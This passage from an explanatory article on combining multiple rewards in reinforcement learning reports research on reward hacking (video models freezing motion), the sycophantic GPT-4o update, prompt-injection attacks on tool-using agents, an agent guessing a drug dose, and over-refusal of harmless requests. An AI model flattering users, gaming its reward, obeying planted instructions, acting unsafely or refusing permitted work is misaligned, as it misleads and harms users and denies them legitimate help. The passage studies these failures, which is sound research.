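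PRISM is closer to a weighted sum than its title suggests. Liang and colleagues derive it from a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty that is large if any reward is low and another penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The ideal mixture is the policy that maximizes this objective.

The policies A (1.0 on physics, 0.2 on identity), B (0.2 and 1.0) and C (0.55 on both) show what this means. Suppose the reference model makes clips of all three types equally often and the second penalty has a strength of 0.1. Without a negative policy, an equal mixture of a physics specialist and an identity specialist makes C clips 23% of the time, the same share as training on equally weighted rewards. A negative policy can change this. If it favors clips whose lower score is poor, C's share rises to 26% with γ = 0.05 and to 58% with γ = 0.5. Liang and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, so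 the negative policy would have only a small effect in this example. (A language model only approximates the ideal mixture, because it applies the weights again at every token.)

In practice, the policies share one network and differ only in a short learned prefix that selects the policy. Each positive policy also updates the shared network, so conflicts can still occur there.

The largest gains came on science questions. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, PRISM scored 62.7 overall, while GDPO, the next best method, scored 45.0. Much of the difference came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81.3% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with at most 27.7% for the other methods. Its accuracy was 33.0%, compared with at most 30.8% for the others. With Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM led by only 69.3 to 68.7 overall, and all methods lowered accuracy on GPQA, though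 PRISM lowered it least, from 33.9% to 31.9%.

In tool calling, PRISM reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO and 52.8% for PRISM without the negative policy. Users can change the weights after training, and raising the weight on correctness, format or length improved the corresponding measure. But PRISM runs every policy for each token, so with three rewards it takes about four times the computation of a single policy, both in training and in use.

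### Distilling specialists into one model

Several developers of large language models now train specialists separately and then teach one model to imitate them, which is called distillation. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), published in January, says the method is meant to cure a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Other reports describe similar problems:

- *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) warns that joint reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks can create conflicts. Its developers trained one specialist for each of these two areas.
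- *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) associates the see-saw with averaging parameters and with fine-tuning in several domains one after another. It describes five specialists.
- *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, including specialists for safety and for declining to answer, and aims to combine them without trading the best performance in one domain for that in another.

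*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describe training a specialist for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and distilling the specialists into one model.

In the most common version, the student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that domain acts as its teacher. The teacher calculates how probable it would have considered each token of the answer. One way to use this, which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe, gives each token the advantage

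log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.10. The student gets feedback on every token instead of one reward for the whole answer.

Two controlled comparisons reached different conclusions about how well this works. Each trained specialists in mathematics, instruction following and programming, and measured how much of the specialists' improvement a single model retained. (They averaged over the domains in slightly different ways.)

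| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% | 49% |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 33% | 33% |
| Combining the specialists' parameter changes | 86% | 72% |
| Plain distillation | 94% | 36% |
| Distillation with balanced domains | not tested | 83% |

The first column comes from Ma and colleagues. Distillation performed best, but joint reinforcement learning showed little evidence of a see-saw, since the shares it retained in the three domains differed by only about six percentage points. Distillation also needed far fewer training examples, though these counts exclude the specialists' earlier training.

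The second column comes from *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026), which found that plain distillation did worse than joint reinforcement learning. It concluded that disagreement between teachers was probably not the main cause. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that influenced the update, because its answers were much shorter. The paper's solution gives short answers more weight, shifts training toward domains where the student is furthest behind, and recalculates the student's probabilities before each update.

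Distillation also has effective weights, because the student minimizes a weighted sum of its distances from the teachers, even if nobody has written down the weights. Ma and colleagues' formula averages over the tokens of each answer, so long answers do not automatically count for more. This may explain part of the difference between the two experiments.

Even when answers are equally long, someone has to decide how strongly each teacher should influence the student. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, note that a student may differ from its teacher and still perform just as well, so they reduce a teacher's influence as the student catches up on the verifiers' scores and increase it if the student falls behind again. *Timing Matters Twice* (2026), which distills three image specialists, also makes a choice about priorities by sampling all tasks equally often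 and setting every weight to 1.

Distillation has a more basic limitation for the milk video. With a language model, mathematics prompts can go to a mathematics teacher, but the video needs good physics, steady frames and the right face all at once. *Self-OPD* (2026) raises this objection to using a separate teacher for each objective, because a single image should score highly on all of them. It adds that every new objective requires another teacher.

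The problem may be smaller when skills carry over between prompts. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) used four image specialists as teachers for a student model, choosing the teacher by prompt type. The student beat the original model on all six measures, including two that no specialist had trained on, but several specialists remained better on their own measures.

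A student can also lose abilities that no teacher covers. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) used teachers with 8 billion parameters to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on agent tasks. Fine-tuning on the teachers' answers recovered 99.3% of their ability but lowered scores in other areas by 14.8 points. Distillation on the student's own answers recovered 73.3% and lowered the other scores by 3.3 points. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra limit such losses by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas without a specialist.

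## Losses that the total score does not show

Reinforcement learning can harm qualities that no component measures. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a similar problem in human workers in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where an employer can measure only part of a job. One of their examples is paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing to drill the tested skills.

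### Effort that moves to the paid task

In the main version of the model, a worker has one supply of attention and can divide it freely among tasks. The burden on the worker depends only on the total, so a bonus for one task draws attention away from the others. In one example, a contractor remodels a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and work done without care is worth nothing. With any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all attention into speed, so the best contract in the model is a fixed wage with no bonus. For this to work, the contractor must do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point.

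In GRPO, the equivalent of a fixed wage is giving every rollout the same reward, which would teach the model nothing. A developer who wants any improvement therefore has to accept that training will somewhat favor the qualities the verifiers measure.

The argument is weaker if work on one task makes the other easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a bonus for the measurable task is then more attractive. The argument is also weaker if an employer can separate the tasks, for example by having one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-level thinking. A video generator's tasks can't be separated this way, because each clip needs every quality at once.

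*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI. Let w be the true importance of a quality, r its weight in the reward, and λ the degree to which the reward drives the AI's behavior, from 0 to 1. The AI then acts as if a scored quality had a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w and an unscored one had a weight of (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that if effort is limited and has diminishing returns, every unscored quality gets less effort than is ideal. Suppose physics, identity and motion each have a true importance of 1, the reward gives the first two a weight of 1 and omits motion, and λ is 0.5. The AI acts on weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, motion gets 11% of the effort instead of a third.

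Before deployment, developers can estimate an index of distortion for each quality by dividing the weight the model acts on by the quality's true importance. Wang and Huang state that a scored quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort, but this is not always true when qualities compete for the same effort. In the example, reward weights of 1.2 for physics and 9 for identity give indexes of 1.1 and 5. Physics then gets only about 5% of the effort, even though the reward overvalues it.

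The proof also assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Generators can violate this assumption. For example, training HunyuanVideo only on motion quality also improved its visual quality. Even where the assumption holds, a quality can get less effort than would be ideal without becoming worse than it was before training. The theory helps a developer decide where to look for losses, but it does not prove that they have occurred.

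### Omitted qualities at their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and raising any attribute uses up a limited resource. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the reward could still increase and optimization would not have finished.

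Their example is a system that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True value |
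|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the reward and the true value rise together. After the second row, the true value falls while the reward keeps rising, so the reward curve does not show where the true value peaks. In the last step, the reward rises 1% and the true value falls 12%.

This result alone does not imply a disaster, because an attribute's minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the true value eventually falls without limit. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far.

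Real training can depart from this model. It may stop long before the reward reaches its maximum, especially with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A rewarded score may also have a ceiling. For example, once every clip passes a face check, sacrificing more motion for that check earns no further reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the system keeps all omitted attributes constant, although this is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is to keep updating the reward to cover whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the system does not waste resources and changes slowly enough for people to correct it.

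### Motion that disappears while the reward rises

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO always gives the higher advantage to the output with the higher total score, even if that output is worse in ways the total does not measure. In video, the total often leaves out motion.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied a composite reward that scored how well a video edit followed the instruction, how well it preserved the source video, and how consistent the frames were over time. The consistency score rose as neighboring frames became more alike, and the surest way to make them alike is to remove all motion. This is what *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls an error of ontology, in which the reward uses the wrong measure for the right concept. That paper distinguishes it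 from giving the right goals the wrong weights and from measuring a goal over too narrow a range.

To test the reward, Li and colleagues made three altered versions of each edited clip. One kept every second frame and showed it twice, another kept every fourth frame and showed it four times, and the third was frozen on the first frame. In 97% of cases, the composite gave its highest score to an altered version, but in a study with 25 raters, 96% of votes favored the original over the mildest alteration.

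The researchers then trained a video editor, UniVideo, on the composite, using the reward's gradient directly instead of GRPO. Motion fell by 28% overall and by 61% among clips that had real motion to begin with, while the score for matching the text rose by 0.05. The 61% figure appears to come from only six videos. Li and colleagues report a sign test in which every video in this subset changed in the same direction, and its p-value of 0.016 is what six out of six would give.

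The effect also depends on the generator. Training CogVideoX-2b with the same composite increased motion by 19%. Using the composite to pick the best of several ordinary outputs caused no comparable loss, so a flaw in a reward can stay harmless until training produces outputs that exploit it.

Comparing a reward's scores with human ratings, the usual way to validate it, would not have revealed this flaw. On unaltered edits, the composite's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, only slightly below the 0.57 for the motion-aware reward that Li and colleagues built as a remedy. But the new reward never scored an altered version above the original in the main test, and training on it changed motion by only +1% on UniVideo and +9% on CogVideoX-2b.

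Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, found a similar decline with one learned reward instead of a composite. They trained the video generator Wan2.1-1.3B against a fixed reward model, with an additional objective that kept it close to real videos. The last three columns show measurements from VBench, which were not part of the reward:

| Training step | Reward | Degree of motion | Image quality | Subject consistency |
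|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

Subject consistency rose as the motion disappeared, so a developer who checked only that measurement would have thought the videos were improving. Su and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator moving away from the kind of video that the reward model had learned to judge. Such a loss can therefore occur because the total score omits a quality or because a score stops measuring what it measured at the start.

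### Losses inside a benchmark average

Averaging held-out metrics can also hide losses. As a remedy, Su and colleagues propose continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos. After 600 steps, the average of six VBench measurements had risen from 81.38 to 84.05. Most of the change came from the degree of motion, which rose from 68.06 to 86.72. Subject consistency fell from 96.35 to 92.89 and image quality from 67.91 to 64.40. The average of the five measurements other than motion fell from 84.05 to 83.52. More motion may be worth these losses, but developers who looked only at the six-measurement average would not see them.

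The TaRoS paper, by a different team also led by a researcher named Li, contains a clearer example in its baseline, DanceGRPO. Li and colleagues used this method to train Wan2.1-1.3B with VideoAlign, a reward model that scores visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. Some of the VBench results were:

| Measurement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 79.58 | 79.46 | −0.12 |
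| Spatial relationships | 68.08 | 62.89 | −5.19 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.92 | 58.99 | −1.93 |
| Multiple objects | 59.14 | 57.54 | −1.60 |
| Object class | 74.84 | 77.68 | +2.84 |
| Scene | 22.38 | 25.79 | +3.41 |

The generator became better at producing the requested kinds of objects and settings but worse at putting objects in the right places. The total barely moved because it combines 16 measurements and gives little weight to any one of them. The published figures fit a formula that weights video quality at 80% and agreement with the prompt at 20%. Spatial relationships are one part of the prompt agreement score, which rose overall from 65.31 to 66.06.

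Some losses are visible only across many clips. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), training the same generator on VideoAlign raised its overall score on VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark, from 52.99 to 53.55, but diversity fell from 58.6 to 52.4. Each clip might look fine on its own even as the clips become more alike. A verifier that scores one clip at a time cannot detect this, so the developer has to compare many outputs.

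DeepSeek-R1's developers, by contrast, disclosed that their language reward made the model's output more readable but less accurate, so anyone who needs accuracy more than readability can disagree with their decision. If the developer of the DanceGRPO model published only the total score, a user who cares about object positions could not make the same judgment.

### Whether more components cure the problem

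An obvious response is to add a reward for whatever was missing. Liang, Zhang and Yang tried this with images in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026). When they trained a generator only on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains what the prompt asked for, the generator produced the right objects but often simplified or omitted the background. Adding a reward from a model of human preferences brought back richer scenes.

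The additional reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe. The shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training, so Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early. A penalty for moving away from the original model slowed the rise in reward, but models trained with and without it showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. The evidence is mainly visual comparison of example images, so it does not establish how much longer a developer can safely train after adding a reward.

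*Diffusion-DRF* provides numbers. Its reward comes from a model that answers questions about text alignment, visual quality and physics. The table shows the overall VBench-2.0 score after training on different sets of questions:

| Questions in the reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 52.99 |
| Physics | 51.81 |
| Text alignment | 52.15 |
| Visual quality | 52.45 |
| Visual quality and physics | 53.20 |
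| Text alignment and physics | 53.55 |
| Text alignment and visual quality | 53.92 |
| All three | 55.38 |

Every single-topic reward made the generator worse overall and every combination made it better, which is good evidence for using several components. Still, training on all three collapsed after about 3,000 steps. The number of components may not explain the whole improvement, because the judge also had a real video for comparison when answering the questions about physics and visual quality. Without matching real videos, the trained generator was no better than the original, within the normal variation between runs.

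A new component also has to measure the quality it is named after. VideoReward, a learned reward that Li and colleagues tested on their altered clips, has a separate score for motion quality. This score averaged −0.65 for the original edits and −0.13 for the frozen ones, and an altered version scored higher than the original in 98% of cases. Adding this score to the composite would probably have worsened the loss of motion.

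Simply rewarding more motion creates a different shortcut, since a model can raise its score by adding jitter. Li and colleagues trained their own reward to reject examples of artificial jitter. Without these examples, it scored real motion above jitter only 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

Wang and Huang argue that verifiers cannot keep up with the number of qualities to check in agents that use tools. Each tool adds a quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who adds a fixed number of checks per tool therefore covers a smaller share of the qualities as the number of tools grows. However, the argument assumes that each quality must be evaluated separately. A single test of the finished program can catch mistakes in many interactions, so the number of verifiers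 can understate how much they cover. Such a test would still miss faults that do not affect its result, such as the agent leaking a password while it works.

### Finding the losses

Plotting each component separately would not have revealed the video editor's loss of motion, because no component measured motion. Detecting such a loss requires a held-out metric, and the most useful ones measure what a model could sacrifice to earn the reward. For example, a developer should measure motion if a component rewards similar frames, and check whether people still turn their heads if a component rewards facial similarity. The metric should also work differently from the reward, because two judge models may miss the same flaws. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the original edits an average of 5.29 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the mildly altered versions 5.38. It reliably penalized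 only the completely frozen clips. Optical flow, which measures movement between frames directly, is simpler but better suited to detecting lost motion.

Small samples can make held-out metrics misleading. Verma reports that the ranking in one evaluation changed when he expanded it from 36 examples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 examples and 2 points with 500. Checking many metrics also makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer tests 16 independent metrics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 56%. A drop in one metric is therefore a reason to repeat the measurement with new samples and, if possible, a second training run.

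A developer can also test the reward before training by damaging good outputs on purpose, as Li and colleagues did with their altered clips. For the milk video, the developer could replace the woman's face halfway through one clip, freeze the milk in midair in another, and change the shape of the glass in a third. The composite score should fall each time. If it rises, training will probably push the model toward the same fault.

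Leaving out one component at a time shows which one is responsible. When Li and colleagues removed the consistency score from their composite, the share of cases in which an altered version won fell from 97% to 62%. With three altered versions and one original, random choice would give 75%. The remaining components were thus slightly better than chance at recognizing the original, while the consistency score favored the altered versions. Leaving a component out of training requires an additional run, but the omitted score then serves as a held-out metric. If it declines, the other components are rewarding behavior that lowers it.

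Even if every component's average rises, fewer outputs may be acceptable. In this example, a clip passes if it scores at least 0.6 on both physics and identity:

| Clip | Before: physics, identity | Passes both | After: physics, identity | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.6 | Yes | 1.0, 0.4 | No |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.7 | Yes | 0.4, 1.0 | No |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.6 | Yes | 0.9, 0.5 | No |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | No | 0.7, 0.7 | Yes |
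| Mean or share | 0.60, 0.60 | 75% | 0.75, 0.65 | 25% |

The combined mean of the two scores rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and neither score's own mean falls, so separate plots of the means would not reveal a problem. But the joint pass rate, the share of clips that pass every check, falls from 75% to 25%. The joint rate also cannot be calculated from the separate pass rates alone. If each of three checks passes 90% of clips, the share that passes all three can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

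A joint pass rate depends on its thresholds and ignores how badly a clip fails, so it is useful to also report the average of each clip's lower score, which falls from 0.575 to 0.50 in the table. Developers can similarly check the worst-scoring group of prompts, since a model may improve on landscapes while getting worse on faces. In the driving test, the equivalent was counting departures from the road separately from progress.

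The outputs with the highest rewards are especially worth checking because training makes them more common. A random sample may contain few examples of a new shortcut, even if many of the highest-reward outputs use it. It also helps to compare each clip with the original model's clip for the same prompt. For example, a viewer may not notice that milk now pours more slowly until they see the original clip.

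Comparing the scores of generated and real videos can show when such a review is urgent. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, the fixed reward model scored generated videos 0.115 higher than real ones before training. The gap grew to 0.199 after 500 steps and 0.241 after 1,000. Since the generated videos were getting worse, the growing gap was a sign that the reward model had become unreliable.

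## Safety rewards added to capability rewards

When a safety reward is added to other rewards, a high enough score on the others can make up for a violation. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* for a model that acts as a caregiver for people with dementia. The model talks to a simulated patient who may insist, for instance, that they have already taken their pills. A judge model scores each conversation from 0 to 8 for progress toward the care task and, in a separate call, decides whether the caregiver did anything dangerous, such as agreeing to a second dose. In the paper's hypothetical example, a conversation with a goal score of 8 and a violation gets a higher advantage than a safe one with a goal score of 5.

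The goal scores alone would not cause this under the paper's version of GRPO, which subtracts 5 points for a violation, because the gap between the goal scores is only 3. But the total also includes up to 8 points for the manner of care and up to 4 for the patient's state at the end, so these scores would be enough:

| Conversation | Goal | Manner | Patient at end | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
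| Unsafe | 8 | 8 | 4 | −5 | 15 |
| Safe | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 14 |

Under GDPO, a large enough lead on the other scores can still outweigh a safety violation. GDPO standardizes the safety score separately, which cancels the size of the penalty, so the effect of a violation depends on how common violations are in the group. The gap between a safe and an unsafe conversation is 2 standard deviations if half of the conversations in the group contain a violation, and 3.3 if one in ten does.

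### A veto on the whole conversation

Song and colleagues' remedy, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum. It ranks the conversations in a group on each of the other scores and spaces the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. Three of these scores cover the whole conversation and two cover single turns (whether the patient became less distressed and less resistant), so the total lies between −5 and 5. If the judge finds a violation, the program replaces this total with −16 for every turn of the conversation.

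No safe conversation can score that low. The penalty also doesn't depend on the rest of the group. If all ten conversations for a prompt contain a violation, the safety component in GRPO has no effect, but the veto still discourages all ten.

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 scenarios. A judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.7, then scored conversations on 200 new ones:

| Training | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
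|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 22.4% |
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn scores, no veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto accounts for most of the drop in violations, and the ranks and turn scores account for the better care. Adding only the veto to GDPO slightly lowered care quality, probably because the model became more cautious without learning what would have helped. Song and colleagues did not test GDPO with a larger weight on the standardized safety score, which might have achieved some of the same reduction in violations.

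They write that the veto prevents a policy from making up for a violation with high rewards on other conversations. That is true of the ranking within a group, but a risky style can still have a positive average advantage, as it can with a large fixed weight on safety. Suppose a bolder style raises the advantage of a typical conversation from 0 to 1 but causes a violation with probability p, and a conversation with a violation has an advantage of −16. The style's average advantage is (1 − p) − 16p, which is positive when p is below 1/17, or about 5.9%.

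The veto also relies heavily on the judge, because a false alarm gives even the best conversation in the group an advantage of −16. To check the training judge, Song and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 review 2,000 conversations from the finished model. The two judges disagreed on 47 of them, or 2.4%, mostly about whether firm guidance amounted to coercion. The reported Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.87. With so few disagreements, that kappa implies that each judge flagged roughly 10% of the conversations, about five times the 2.1% in the main results. The measured violation rate therefore seems to depend a good deal on which model is the judge.

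### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a new reward weakening an old one is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

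OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

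A reward can lose influence this way even if nobody changes its weight. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model produces one candid answer and one flattering answer:

| Answer | Primary reward | User rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The primary reward still scores the candid answer 0.3 higher, but training now makes the flattering answer more likely. OpenAI has not published its weights or scores for this update and called its explanation an early assessment, so the example only illustrates how the effect could arise.

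OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. The loss was probably masked during training, and it was unscored afterward because none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy.

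The user test was also a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the reward was based on. If users tend to rate flattery highly, flattery raises both the reward and the test results, so the mistake looks like an improvement. OpenAI has since said it will measure sycophancy before releases and treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch even when user tests look good.

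### Task success and security in agents

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions that an attacker has planted there. It can resist the attack by ignoring them. Not using its tools at all would also be safe, but would make the agent useless. Hu and colleagues trained agents for this situation in AgentDojo, a simulated environment, with two equally weighted rewards, one for completing the user's task and one for keeping the attacker from succeeding. They also tested the agents on two benchmarks not used in training.

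The first two columns of results show how often the agents completed tasks when nobody was attacking them, and the last shows how often attacks succeeded on InjecAgent:

| Model | Training | AgentDojo tasks | Agent Security Bench tasks | InjecAgent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 28.6% | 10.0% | 27.1% |
| | GRPO | 52.4% | 21.8% | 8.8% |
| | CorrGRPO | 95.2% | 26.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.1% | 64.8% | 36.2% |
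| | GRPO | 90.5% | 30.0% | 13.5% |
| | CorrGRPO | 85.7% | 59.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 71.4% | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| | GRPO | 85.7% | 60.0% | 13.9% |
| | CorrGRPO | 85.7% | 70.0% | 8.0% |

GRPO made the 7B model far more successful at tasks in AgentDojo, where it trained, and better at resisting attacks. The resistance carried over to Agent Security Bench, but task success there fell by more than half. A developer who tested the model only in AgentDojo would have seen both rewards improve.

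The loss is better supported than the gain, because it was measured on 400 Agent Security Bench cases, while the gain was measured on only 21 AgentDojo tasks without an attack. The rise from 38.1% to 90.5% means that the model completed 19 of those tasks instead of 8. The other two models show no such loss under GRPO, so adding the two rewards does not always cause it. CorrGRPO, which changes the balance between prompts, avoided most of the loss, so that balance may have been part of the cause.

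On Agent Security Bench, the 7B model trained with GRPO completed more tasks under attack (41.8%) than without an attack (30.0%). This difference remains unexplained, but Hu and colleagues define both rewards for conversations that contain an attack, so the model may have adapted to such conversations at the expense of tasks without one.

### Dangerous ways to carry out harmless requests

Agents can also cause harm that nobody intends. In an example from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), a user asked for an increase in a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety on scales from 0 to 3. After safety training, the model asked which dose the user wanted, which scored 2 for helpfulness and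 3 for safety.

Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on such tasks, using direct preference optimization. This method trains a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two recorded attempts, so it does not add rewards during training. Some models trained on safety, some on helpfulness, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of both. A different judge scored the results, to keep the models from merely learning one judge's habits.

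Plaut found that safety training largely survived later training on helpfulness. Models trained only on safety were safer than models trained only on helpfulness, and models trained on safety first and helpfulness second kept 84% of that lead on average. Models trained in the opposite order kept only 4% to 11% of the corresponding lead in helpfulness.

Across the trained models, larger gains in safety came with larger losses in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). Training on the average of both scores only produced another model with roughly the same tradeoff, although better results were possible. One of the judges gave GPT-5.1, whose attempts were part of the training data, 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety.

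The tasks do not seem to force this tradeoff. In the recorded attempts, safety and helpfulness had almost no correlation (R² = 0.01), and an agent could earn full marks on both by looking up the missing information before acting. The scoring may explain part of the tradeoff. Asking the user instead of acting typically lowers the helpfulness score by one point, so a model that learns to ask more often scores higher on safety and lower on helpfulness, even if the user would want it to ask.

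Plaut does not claim to know the cause. Far fewer pairs were available for training on the average of both scores, and safety might have persisted only because the helpfulness training was ineffective. The study also covers just one benchmark and no models near the state of the art.

In search agents, by contrast, capability training can erode safety. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) trained agents only to answer factual questions correctly, then gave them harmful requests from a set called StrongREJECT. Training with the PPO algorithm raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's share of harmful answers from 27.3% to 36.3%. With GRPO, the share fell to 20.0% for the same model and goal, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that training for usefulness increases the risk. Whether capability training erodes safety apparently depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

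### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, programming or other unrelated work. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compared several methods of safety training on reasoning models of three sizes. The table shows the change in the average of five benchmarks for mathematics, programming and general knowledge, in percentage points:

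| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (imitation of safe answers) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| TARS (reinforcement learning) | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| PPO, one safety reward | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO, one safety reward | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| SAVeR² | +1.5 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

Most methods lose a few points, and the loss does not grow steadily with model size. SAVeR² nearly avoided this loss, but its training also rewarded solving problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects, while the PPO and GRPO versions had only a safety reward. Some of its advantage may come from the extra practice on these problems. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the same problems without a safety reward.

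The averages also hide a decline in SAVeR²'s own results. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 39.76% to 33.73%. In the average, small gains elsewhere offset a little under half of this drop.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything is never harmful, so a safety reward alone gives it no reason to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Refusing the harmless ones is called over-refusal. Sun and colleagues measured it on three sets of harmless prompts, alongside safety on harmful prompts, for the 7-billion-parameter model:

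| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 | 67.0 |
| SAVeR² without harmless prompts in training | 47.7% | 99.0 | 68.4 |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts in training | 22.3% | 96.1 | 85.9 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of the safety score and the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse. The first two versions have almost the same mean, though one gives unsafe responses to about half of the harmful prompts and the other refuses about half of the harmless ones.

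When the refusal rate reached 47.7%, SAVeR² already rewarded useful answers, but only on harmful prompts, where a useful answer means a refusal with constructive advice. The rate fell only after Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them. It was still almost five times as high as before safety training, and the safety score was about three points lower than without the harmless prompts.

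Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that models refuse too much because they don't examine a suspicious request before deciding. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two rewards for harmful prompts, one for a safe final answer and one for reasoning that explores unsafe interpretations of the request. They used a separate reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts.

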